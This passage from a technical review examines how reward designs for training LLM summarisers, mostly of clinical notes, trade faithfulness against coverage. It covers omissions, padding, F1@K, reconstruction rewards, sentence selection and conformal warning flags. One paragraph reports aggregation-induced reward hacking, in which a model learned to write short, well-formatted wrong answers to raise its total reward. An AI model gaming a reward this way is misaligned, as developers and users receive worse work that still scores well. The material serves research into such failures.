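Every model here except Claude produced more broad conclusions with the accuracy prompt than with any other, while Claude produced the fewest with it. Prompting a model for accuracy is very different from training it on a verifier's verdicts, so this result doesn't show that faithfulness training would also backfire.

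Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters may prefer confident, widely applicable statements to precise ones with qualifications, and the model may learn to drop the qualifications. If so, training for helpfulness helps cause these omissions, and a strict faithfulness reward might reduce them. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test this explanation. Sampling settings also had an effect, with the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

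A short summary can keep its qualifiers. Experts' summaries of medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of the same articles than in the experts'.

### Other causes of omission

Clinicians also leave out more than they get wrong. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinicians' notes averaged one error and four omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies between one collection of clinicians' notes and the transcripts. A high proportion of omissions is therefore not a sign that a summariser was trained for faithfulness.

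Faulty transcription causes some omissions, but probably a minority. In the audit by Anderson and colleagues, notes averaged 16.4 errors, while about three transcription errors per consultation affected the note. Kernberg and colleagues did not use automatic transcription, and omissions were still the most common error.

Sometimes a note lacks information because the scribe never received it. *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026) attributes missing examination findings to doctors who had not described them aloud in enough detail. These are not omissions by the summariser as defined here, because the source did not contain the findings. Adding video can help, and *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) reports only 10 omissions among 2,160 items of information from simulated medication histories.

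Long sources add to the difficulty. Kernberg and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4's notes were less accurate for longer transcripts and for those with more key facts, although they had only 14 cases. In the older *FABLES* study of novels, readers reported missing information in summaries by every model tested. Author biographies and dedications at the ends of the books also had too much influence on the summaries.

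Which facts a model omits also depends partly on chance. Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times with the same prompt. Nearly 30% of the key facts were correct in only one or two of the three notes, so a single note can't show which facts a model tends to omit.

### A comparison that would isolate training

Vendors rarely publish how they train their models. Anderson and colleagues say this prevented them from analysing how differences between the models affected the results. None of these audits compares a product with an otherwise identical model that had no faithfulness training.

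Comparing successive models from one company comes a little closer to isolating the effect of faithfulness training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department visits. Hallucinations appeared in 64% of GPT-3.5's summaries and 42% of GPT-4's, and clinically relevant omissions in 50% and 47%. Hallucinations fell without a rise in omissions, but the two models differ in far more than faithfulness training. GPT-4's most common hallucination was also unusual. According to *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the model filled in details that had been blacked out to protect patients' privacy.

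A better comparison would start with two copies of one model:

1. Train one copy with a faithfulness reward. Train the other for the same number of steps on the same consultations, but with a reward that ignores faithfulness, such as one for correct formatting.
2. Give both copies the same accurate transcripts, prompt, length limit and sampling settings, and have each write several notes per consultation.
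3. Have clinicians agree on the key facts before they see any notes, then check the notes without knowing which copy wrote them.
4. Compare the numbers of omitted key facts and unsupported claims per note.

Repeating the test with notes of equal length would show whether any loss of coverage came from shorter notes or from a poorer choice of facts.

The test would need more consultations than the human audits used. The products that Anderson and colleagues tested omitted about 20% of key facts on average. Suppose faithfulness training raised this to 23%, matching the three-point loss of coverage that Pham and colleagues measured in question answering with a KL penalty. Researchers would need about 2,900 key facts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the 5% significance level, if omissions were independent. With a checklist of about 62 facts per consultation, that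 means nearly 50 consultations instead of 14. Testing both models on the same consultations would reduce the number, while omissions that cluster in particular consultations would increase it.

Outside researchers could run this test on an open-weight model, but testing a commercial scribe would require the vendor to provide both versions.

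## Rewards that also pay for coverage

Most of the reinforcement learning runs described so far rewarded faithfulness and then tried to limit the side effects. A developer can instead add a second reward for coverage. This requires measuring coverage during training and deciding how much lost coverage is as bad as a false claim, and published designs have had problems with both.

### A small penalty for thin answers

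Wang and colleagues expected their models to write less, so they added a penalty to prevent it. Their reward for long answers is all-or-nothing, minus up to 0.2 for formatting errors and up to 0.2 for low information density. An LLM judge sets the density penalty at 0 for a rich answer, 0.1 for an answer with some additional detail, and 0.2 for an answer that gives only what the question asked for.

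The researchers trained two models partly on questions about supplied documents, including requests for full and partial summaries. They tested the models on FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers based on a supplied document. The table gives the results of the runs in which only the final answer was judged. Its last two columns are the number of claims multiplied by the share that the verifier supported or rejected.

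| Model | Fully supported answers | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, before | 35.0% | 14.2 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| MiMo 7B, after | 82.3% | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 47.1% | 8.5 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 82.4% | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

Each model lost about three supported claims for every unsupported claim it removed. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the lost claims mattered to the reader, so the table shows a loss of detail, but not necessarily of key facts. The same language model judged claims in both training and this test, which may exaggerate the gain in accuracy.

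The penalty was too small to prevent this. If the test results are a fair guide to the rewards in training, MiMo's original answers would have earned at most 0.35 on average. Its later answers would have earned at least 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62, even if all of them had received the full density penalty. The penalty would have had to be 0.47 to cancel this advantage, but a penalty that large would also make it worthwhile to write detailed answers that contain an unsupported claim two-thirds of the time.

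The same thing happens with a single key fact. In the clinic example, dropping the ramipril instruction raises the expected all-or-nothing reward by 0.23, more than the largest possible density penalty. The judge would probably not apply that penalty for one missing sentence anyway, since AI judges are poor at detecting single omissions.

The all-or-nothing part of the reward is largely responsible. MiMo's share of supported claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, so a reward based on that share would have risen by only 0.10, and a density penalty of 0.2 could have outweighed that gain. Wang and colleagues tried such a reward and report a marginal advantage in claim-level accuracy, but they don't discuss whether it affected detail.

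They also tried two other ways to keep answers detailed:

- **Comparison with the original model.** A judge compared each answer with one from the model before training, and the answer earned a bonus if the judge found it more informative. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose, and the researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.
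- **Claim count.** The bonus was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, up to a maximum of 1. Answers did become longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. A false claim raises the count as much as a true one.

### Rewarding the number of supported claims

Counting only supported claims avoids that last problem. For closed-book questions, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the reward

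S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × relevance,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that web searches support. Relevance is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

They tested several weights on Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

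| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
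| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the detail bonus produced answers that were the most precise but the least popular. The model had learned to add true general statements that were barely related to the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Such padding is the opposite failure to omission. Like Authored-Sentence Credit, the detail bonus rewards supported statements whether or not they convey a key fact.

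The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. The researchers chose the version with no detail bonus as their main model, so that bonus cannot explain the model's higher count of supported claims.

A detail bonus lowers the inclusion threshold for further claims. The main model's answers averaged 29.0 supported claims and 10.8 unsupported ones. At those counts, the precision term alone gives a threshold of 71%. A λ of 0.01 lowers it to 70%, and a λ of 0.1 to 63%. In the clinic example, the precision term is higher with five claims than with six, and including the ramipril instruction raises the reward only once λ reaches about 0.11.

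The shorter training run by Amatya and colleagues, which made biographies less detailed, also updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Answers to general fact-seeking instructions changed in the same way as the biographies, with precision rising from 61.9% to 64.7% and supported claims falling from 20.0 to 18.1 per answer. The average reward barely changed during the run.

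Most of this loss of detail came before reinforcement learning. In the comparison on common test questions, the model made 12.0 supported claims per biography before fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 10.3, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more, to 10.1. In the original study, fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers had also cut supported claims, from 23.5 to 17.5, before full-length reinforcement learning raised them to 29.0. The reproduction is therefore weak evidence against the reward, but it suggests that the gain in detail depends on a long training run.

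The relevance term can do little to discourage padding. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one trained model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The model was trained without the relevance term, but that term is worth at most 0.1, so including it would not have made the answer score badly. Other methods that produced long answers had about as much padding, so this reward probably didn't cause the padding, but it did nothing to discourage it.

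### How F1@K sets the balance

Another way to give credit for detail is to train on F1@K, an F1 score that uses S/K, up to a maximum of 1, as its estimate of recall. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. As long as S is no greater than K, the score simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the precision term of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues with K in place of 1. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being accepted is above S/(T + K), which is half the current score and therefore never above 50%. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise further, so another claim helps only if it is about as reliable as the rest of the answer.

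Which of these two rules applies depends on K. For the clinic claims, if K is 8, the number of key facts in the record, all six claims score 0.78 and the best five score 0.73, so the ramipril instruction is worth including. If K is 3, four claims have the highest expected score, 0.98, and all six score 0.95.

Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so an answer's score depends on the other models in the study. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with several values of K. The original model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. A model that usually answered in a few words scored 0.164 and 0.034, so the higher value penalised brevity much more heavily.

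A high K can also encourage guessing. FactAlign, another method in the reproduction study, trains a model to favour answers whose F1@100 is above the model's own average. The untrained Llama model averaged 46 claims per answer, of which 30.5 were supported. At those counts, adding a claim raises the expected F1@100 if the claim has at least a 21% chance of being right.

The results for FactAlign were mixed. The published model made about as many claims as the original, but unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. It also learned from labels on individual sentences, which may have discouraged guesses. When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with FactAlign but left out its general-purpose data, answers became shorter and claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100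 fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object that a single K for a whole dataset cannot reflect how much there is to say about each question. Summarisation has the same problem, since a long meeting contains more key facts than a short phone call. Setting K separately for each source would help, but S would still include trivial claims.

### Rebuilding hidden parts of the source

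A summariser has its source, so a developer can measure recall against that source instead of estimating it from a count. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, did this without a list of key facts. Their summariser shortens the history of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and needs to remember earlier ones. Training works as follows:

1. The summariser, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, summarises the older part of a history.
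2. A program divides that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
3. A second model, which does not change during training, reads the summary and everything still visible and tries to write out the hidden blocks.
4. An LLM judge compares each attempt with the original block. Recall is the share of the original content that the attempt recovered, and precision is the share of the attempt that the original supports.
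5. The reward is the average of recall plus precision, minus 0.1 times the summary's length as a share of the maximum allowed.

Suppose the program hid the sentence about penicillin in Ms Hale's record. The second model could restore it from the good summary but not from the one that omits the allergy, so the omission would lower the reward. No one would need to put the allergy on a list beforehand.

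Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with one based on a judge's overall rating of the summary, keeping the starting model, data, amount of training and length penalty the same. They measured how well agents using the summaries searched the web and repaired software, and how well a model answered questions about long conversations.

| Training | Web search | Software repair | Memory questions |
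|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Judge's overall rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Full history, no summary | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Reconstruction was better in all three tests, and training on the overall rating made the answers to memory questions worse than no training. This is the most direct evidence that testing for specific content gives a better training signal than asking a judge whether a summary is good. But on questions that draw on several conversations, the score fell from 0.51 without training to 0.41 with reconstruction. The gap between 0.47 and 0.77 on memory questions shows that the summaries also left out a great deal.

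The length penalty has to be mild. At 0.1, halving a summary of the maximum length reduces the penalty by only 0.05, so the cut is not worthwhile if recall and precision together fall by more than that. Doubling the penalty to 0.2 lowered the web search score from 0.48 to 0.45 and the memory score from 0.47 to 0.38. At 0.01, the summaries became longer without a matching gain in performance.

A reconstruction reward does not weight facts by importance. A passage about roadworks or a wedding counts as much as an equally long one about medication, so a summariser with little space could fill it with the wrong details. The second model can also predict routine content without the summary, which shifts the reward towards facts that are hard to predict, such as an unusual allergy but also an unusual excuse for lateness. A false statement lowers the reward only if it leads the second model to write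 something wrong, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how faithful the summaries were.

### Rewarding usefulness

A developer can favour important content by rewarding a summary for helping with a later task. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) rewards a running summary according to how much it raises the probability of information that will be needed later, such as the answer to a question about a scientific paper. A separate model estimates that probability with and without the summary, and the reward is based on the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. This prevents a summary from earning a high reward just because the question is easy.

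Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward on its own would encourage fabrication. If the target were Ms Hale's diagnosis, the model would be rewarded for inventing a sentence about crackling sounds in her chest, because that false sentence would make "chest infection" easier to predict. They therefore add a reward for consistency, which is higher when the new summary shares more information with the earlier summary and the latest input. Fabrication is the opposite of the risk in faithfulness training, which is omission.

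Rewarding summaries for usefulness can also cause omission. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes summaries of information about a user from several sources. One version of the training rewarded summaries for raising the probability of the correct label in a prediction task. The summaries then concentrated on the user's activities, which were the strongest evidence, and included little from the other sources. A model trained to write clinic summaries that help predict the next prescription might leave out the return visit for the same reason.

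### Topics, criteria and entailment

Other designs compare a summary with topics, a written set of criteria or a human summary. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* uses topics. A language model lists short topic phrases for each document and for the summary, and a program calculates how similar in meaning each source phrase is to each summary phrase. Coverage is the average similarity between each source topic and its closest match in the summary, and precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and its closest match in the source. The reward combines the harmonic mean of coverage and precision with a separate reward for staying near a target length.

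For news articles, coverage rose from 0.513 to 0.540 and precision from 0.622 to 0.676. For paragraphs about related scientific work, coverage rose from 0.490 to 0.554 and precision from 0.480 to 0.560. These figures are average similarities, so 0.540 does not mean the summaries covered 54% of the topics. They also use the same kind of matching as the reward, but an outside judge, GPT-4.1, rated the trained model's news summaries better in 148 of 200 comparisons.

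The length reward was necessary because summaries in early trials were up to five times the target length. The same researchers considered measuring quality with an entailment score, but found that human summaries sometimes scored lower than machine summaries that closely followed the first paragraph of a source. Scoring only for support can therefore favour a summary that ignores most of its source documents.

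*Beyond Overlap Metrics* instead has a judge score summaries of conversations on four criteria: key information (40% of the score), understanding of what the speakers imply (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%). The full reward adds this score to measures of similarity to a human summary and a reward for matching its length. Including the judge's score raised the share of supported claims from 68.5% to 83.5% in the version that reasons before it writes. Word overlap with the human summaries fell by about one point. This is good evidence that faithfulness improved, but the study did not measure coverage separately, so it is unclear whether the key information criterion had any effect.

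An earlier design, *SWING* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2023), used textual entailment to train for both coverage and faithfulness. It used entailment models to find content in a human summary that the machine's summary had missed, and trained the summariser to include it. A second signal taught the model to distinguish factually consistent sentences from inconsistent ones. Automatic measures and human ratings on two sets of conversations supported the claim that the method balanced coverage and faithfulness. Because the missing content comes from a human summary, the method cannot teach a model to include a key fact that the human writer left out.

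### Combining the scores

Most of these designs add the scores together with fixed weights, but the weights don't reliably predict what the model will learn. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, the faithfulness criterion accounts for only about 7% of the highest possible reward, yet faithfulness improved considerably. Under GRPO, a score has little influence if it barely varies within a group. If all eight summaries in a group score 0.9 for faithfulness and between 0.3 and 0.9 for coverage, coverage alone decides which ones training reinforces. The topic-based method compensates by giving less weight to scores that vary more.

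A fixed-weight sum of rewards can also rise while one of its parts falls. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for accuracy, format and length. In five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. On one set of questions answered from retrieved passages, training with fixed weights similarly raised citation quality from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered correctness from 22.2 to 18.0.

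Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to any score that lags, fluctuates or stops improving. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 55.9% before training, 60.7% after training with this method and 37.5% after training with fixed weights. They did not test the method on faithfulness and coverage, but a summariser that learns quickly to avoid unsupported claims and slowly to find key facts would face the same difficulty.

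A developer could also multiply the two scores, or set a minimum for faithfulness and reward coverage only in summaries that reach it. The table compares these rules on five possible summaries of Ms Hale's visit. The "careless" summary has all eight key facts and four invented claims. The "padded" summary is the X-ray summary with 11 trivial but supported claims added, so 19 of its 20 claims are supported. The highest score in each column is in bold.

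| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage | Equal weights | 80% faithfulness, 20% coverage | Product | Coverage if faithfulness is at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.563 | 0.825 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| No-allergy | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.938 | **0.975** | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| X-ray | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.944 | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Careless | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0 |
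| Padded | 0.95 | 1.00 | **0.975** | 0.960 | **0.950** | **1.000** |

Under a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. With 80% of the weight on faithfulness, a summary that gives only the diagnosis scores 0.825, more than the careless summary. Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a summary that conveys almost nothing then scores close to zero however faithful it is. The harmonic mean in the topic-based reward has a similar effect.

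Of these rules, only the minimum scores the summary that omits the allergy well above the one with the unsupported X-ray remark. That suits a developer who considers any invention unacceptable, although a doctor might well prefer the unsupported remark to a missing allergy. The minimum can also slow learning early in training, because if every summary in a group falls below it, they all earn 0 and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A developer could avoid this by rewarding faithfulness below the minimum and coverage only above it.

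None of the four rules penalises padding. The padded summary keeps the invented X-ray and adds nothing that a doctor needs, yet it scores highest under three of the rules. Repetition could have the same effect, since Amatya and colleagues found that their checker counted near-identical claims separately. A length penalty discourages padding, but it also discourages including key facts that take many words, such as the ramipril instruction with its condition. Penalising only sentences that convey no key fact would avoid this, provided the list of key facts was complete.

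Limiting the number of unsupported claims, instead of their share, would stop a model from diluting an error with trivia. But the limit has to allow for the verifier's mistakes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a rule that allows no rejected claims would fail the good summary of Ms Hale's visit 34% of the time and the no-allergy summary 30%. With coverage as the reward, the good summary still earns more on average (0.66 against 0.61), so the model still gains by including the allergy.

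## Setting the balance by instruction, selection or warning flags

Training with a combined reward gives every reader the same balance, but a receptionist and a doctor need different facts from Ms Hale's record. A developer can instead let each user ask for a fuller or shorter summary, or select the summary's sentences from a set of candidates using adjustable weights. A third option is to leave the summary unchanged and warn the reader about what may be wrong or missing.

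### Asking for a fuller or shorter summary

Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained models to respond to three prompts: one for completeness over conciseness, one for conciseness over completeness and one for a balance. They used 12,000 training examples from Song and colleagues' collection of scored summaries, covering news, how-to articles and everyday conversations.

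For each document, the program gathers 15 candidate summaries, 14 from the collection and one the model has just written. FineSurE, the key-fact method described earlier, scores them for coverage and conciseness. The training loss is the sum of three losses.

The ranking loss makes better candidates more probable than worse ones. If candidate k ranks above candidate j, the pair contributes

max(0, sⱼ − sₖ + λ(j − k)),

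where s is a candidate's average log-probability per token. The contribution is zero once the better candidate leads by a margin that grows with the gap in rank. Candidates rank by coverage plus conciseness, with a small adjustment towards whichever quality the prompt favours.

The second loss compares the model's own summary with the best candidate:

max(0, (best candidate's score − own summary's score) × probability of own summary).

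The model can reduce this loss by making its own summary less probable when a better one exists. The control loss has the same form but uses the ratio of coverage to conciseness instead of the score. A prompt for completeness pushes the ratio up, a prompt for conciseness pushes it down, and a prompt for balance pushes it towards 1.

As a target, the ratio can reward padding. Adding the wedding to the good summary of Ms Hale's visit leaves coverage at 100% and cuts conciseness to 83%, which raises the ratio from 1.0 to 1.2 although the reader learns no further key fact. The other two losses discourage such padding, but they can also favour an omission. Coverage and conciseness add up to 1.83 for the padded summary and 1.88 for the one that omits the allergy. The adjustment for a completeness prompt, apparently a tenth of the difference between coverage and conciseness, changes these totals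 to 1.85 and 1.86, so the summary without the allergy still ranks higher.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for Song and colleagues' DPO-trained model, which was not trained to follow these prompts. For the completeness and conciseness prompts, the published averages exclude summaries that scored 100% on both measures. The figures in brackets include these summaries, using their published share.

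| Model | Prompt favours | Coverage | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | Completeness | 73% (76%) | 52% (57%) | 83% |
| | Balance | 70% | 69% | 80% |
| | Conciseness | 57% (68%) | 76% (82%) | 83% |
| Llama, after training | Completeness | 72% (78%) | 64% (72%) | 85% |
| | Balance | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| | Conciseness | 52% (68%) | 92% (95%) | 80% |
| Song and colleagues' model | Completeness | 63% (73%) | 73% (80%) | 85% |
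| | Balance | 68% | 97% | 84% |
| | Conciseness | 46% (62%) | 99% (99%) | 85% |

With the restored figures, asking the trained model for completeness instead of balance raises coverage by about three points and lowers conciseness by 13. The full range of coverage, from 68% to 78%, is only slightly wider than before training. The range did not widen on a second automatic evaluator's five-point scale, where the gap in completeness between the two extreme prompts was 0.72 before training and 0.68 afterwards. Training therefore improved the summaries more than it improved control over them. GPT-4 Turbo, which received the same prompts and no special training, had higher coverage than the trained Llama under all three prompts.

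Five annotators compared pairs of the trained model's summaries that had the same number of sentences, and chose the more complete one in each pair. Their choices matched the prompts 85% of the time, so the prompts changed what the summaries conveyed as well as their length. Each annotator saw only 20 pairs, and individual agreement with the prompts ranged from 65% to 95%.

Faithfulness was not scored during the main training runs. Average faithfulness stayed at 82% for Llama and 85% for Qwen, but Mistral's fell from 90% to 81%. The second evaluator rated Mistral at 92% both times, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

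Liu and colleagues also trained Llama to favour either completeness or faithfulness, depending on the prompt. Switching from the completeness prompt to the faithfulness prompt raised faithfulness from 73% to 86% and lowered coverage from 77% to 72%. Restoring the perfect summaries reduces the loss of coverage to about two points. The untrained model scored almost the same under both prompts. A model can therefore learn to become more faithful on request with a small loss of key facts, at least when both qualities are scored in training.

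The training fits on one GPU and, unlike DPO, needs no second copy of the model for comparison, although an outside model must score each new summary. Choosing between prompts adds no computation for the user. The user can set only a general direction, however, and a summary written for completeness can still omit the penicillin allergy.

### Choosing sentences within a budget

In Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, the language model only proposes sentences, and a separate program chooses among them. Ri and colleagues' reranking picked one whole summary from nine, whereas this method can combine sentences from several:

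1. The model writes 12 summaries of the source.
2. A program splits them into sentences and removes exact duplicates.
3. It scores each sentence for relevance, by word overlap with the source, and for factuality, using a verifier called MiniCheck. It also measures how similar each pair of sentences is.
4. It rescales the scores so that the lowest in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
5. It chooses a set of sentences within the budget and puts them in the order of the source.

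A sentence's utility is

u = (relevance weight × relevance) + (factuality weight × factuality).

One version of the selector maximises the total utility of the chosen sentences minus a penalty for each similar pair. The main experiments use a formula that multiplies the qualities of the sentences and favours varied sets. If no two sentences are similar, both versions choose those with the highest utility.

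Suppose Ms Hale's summary can have at most three sentences and the pool contains these six. The relevance figures and the verifier's probabilities are invented.

| Sentence about | Relevance | Verifier's probability | Rescaled factuality | Utility, equal weights | Utility, factuality weighted 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 | **0.59** | **0.75** |
| Penicillin allergy | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.96 | **0.55** | **0.71** |
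| Ramipril instruction | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 | **0.55** | 0.60 |
| Return visit | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.45 | **0.67** |
| Daughter's wedding | 0.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Invented X-ray | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The equal weights are 0.33 each, the paper's default, and the other weights are 0.2 and 0.6. Bold marks the chosen sentences. With equal weights, the selector keeps the risky ramipril instruction because it scores 0.6 higher than the return visit on relevance and only 0.3 lower on factuality. The selector keeps the instruction as long as factuality has less than about twice the weight of relevance. When factuality has three times the weight, the selector chooses the return visit instead.

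Because of the rescaling, an unrelated hallucination can determine whether the selector keeps a sentence, even if the verifier's probability for that sentence does not change. If no candidate summary had invented an X-ray, the ramipril instruction would be the least certain sentence in the pool, and its factuality would be rescaled to 0. Its utility under equal weights would fall to 0.33, and the selector would choose the return visit instead.

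The budget does guard against one form of omission, because the main selector always uses every sentence allowed if the pool is large enough, so it cannot improve faithfulness by choosing fewer. With a budget of four sentences on CNN/DailyMail news articles, its summaries averaged 80 words, compared with 62 for the same BART model writing normally. The score from AlignScore, a checker not used in selection, rose from 91.6 to 94.6. The gain was larger for summaries of several related articles, where the score for a model called PRIMERA rose from 53.3 to 71.3.

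Overlap with human summaries fell in every main comparison. ROUGE-1, which measures matching single words, fell from 41.1 to 36.7 for PRIMERA and from 39.0 to 26.4 for Llama on CNN/DailyMail. Different wording could explain part of this, but losing key facts would also lower the scores, and Wang and colleagues did not count key facts.

Human annotators, however, preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 blind comparisons and the normal one in 26. They gave the selected summaries an average of 4.3 out of 5 for capturing the most important information, compared with 3.7 for the normal ones. Only one student judged each pair, so the study could not measure agreement between annotators.

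In one example, Llama's normal summary of a court case about a Libyan dissident left out his allegations of kidnapping and torture. The assembled summary included them because another candidate summary mentioned them. Selection cannot recover a fact that all 12 candidates omit.

Changing the weights had a modest effect. For PRIMERA, favouring factuality instead of relevance raised the MiniCheck score from 75.7 to 80.4 and lowered overlap with human summaries from 33.6 to 32.8. MiniCheck also guides the selection, so its scores probably overstate how well the method works. For BART on CNN/DailyMail, favouring relevance lowered overlap with human summaries, which suggests that word overlap with the source is a poor guide to what people consider important.

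Selection requires no retraining, but each summary requires generating 12 drafts and checking every candidate sentence. Joining sentences from different drafts can also make the text less coherent, and annotators rated the selected summaries slightly lower for coherence.

### How conformal calibration sets a warning threshold

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) flags possible errors in medical summaries without changing the draft. It marks summary sentences that may lack support and, separately, source sentences that may contain important information the summary omits.

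To detect hallucinations, a judge gives each summary sentence a support score from 0 to 1, and CARE flags the sentence if its score is at or below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more hallucinations but produces more false alarms. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using documents whose errors are already known.

Suppose a hospital has 99 such documents and will accept an unflagged hallucination in at most 15% of new ones. For each threshold, a program counts the calibration documents that contain at least one unflagged hallucination. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

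(documents with a miss + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) ≤ 0.15.

This permits 14 misses. If the only options were thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which gave 22, 16 and 13 misses respectively, the program would choose 0.7.

The rule works because the new document comes from the same population as the other 99. If someone shuffled all 100, each would be equally likely to be the new one, so the new document's chance of containing a miss would equal the share of misses among the 100. The hospital does not know whether the new document will contain a miss, so the rule adds 1 to count it as a miss in advance. The guarantee does not require an accurate judge. When Bedi and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as the judge, calibration met the target by flagging every summary sentence, which made the flags useless.

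To detect omissions, CARE uses two scores for each source sentence, one for its importance and one for how likely the summary is to lack its content. It flags the sentence only if both scores reach their thresholds. The loss for a document is the share of its omissions that remain unflagged, so failing to flag one of 20 gives a loss of 0.05.

The program has to calibrate the two thresholds together. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then filtered out sentences that seemed to be in the summary already, the average loss was 19% to 50%, above the 15% target. The filter had removed true omissions along with the false alarms.

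CARE instead uses a fixed list of 441 threshold pairs, ordered in advance from permissive to strict. A statistical test checks whether each pair's calibration results rule out an average loss above 15%. Testing stops at the first pair that fails, and CARE uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. There is at most a 5% chance that CARE chooses a pair whose true average loss exceeds the 15% target. The method needs at least 19 calibration documents, because with 18 even zero loss on every document would not pass the test (0.85¹⁸ is 0.054, just above 5%).

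### What the guarantees cover

Both guarantees hold on average across documents, not for each patient. They also depend on new documents resembling the calibration documents. When the researchers calibrated on short hospital discharge records and tested on long ones, 17.5% had an unflagged hallucination, above the 15% target. Omission thresholds transferred better, exceeding the target in only one of 20 tests on a different dataset, at 15.5%.

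A developer would also need to recalibrate the flags after changing the summariser or retraining it for faithfulness. CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of the sentences in summaries written by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 14% for Llama 3.3 70B on the same datasets.

GPT-5 identified the known errors in the calibration documents, using a human summary as a guide to what was important. Two clinicians independently labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations. CARE failed to flag 6.7% of the omissions labelled by one clinician and 21.0% of those labelled by the other. The sample is small, but it shows that whether CARE meets the 15% limit depends on who labels the omissions.

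### How many flags a reader must check

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of five kinds of document. GPT-5-mini judged every sentence five times, and the target was 15% for both types of error. The last column gives the share of documents with at least one unflagged omission.

| Source | Source sentences | Summary sentences flagged | Source sentences flagged | Average loss, omissions | Documents with an unflagged omission |
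|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.2 | 2.1 (26%) | 2.0% | 3% |
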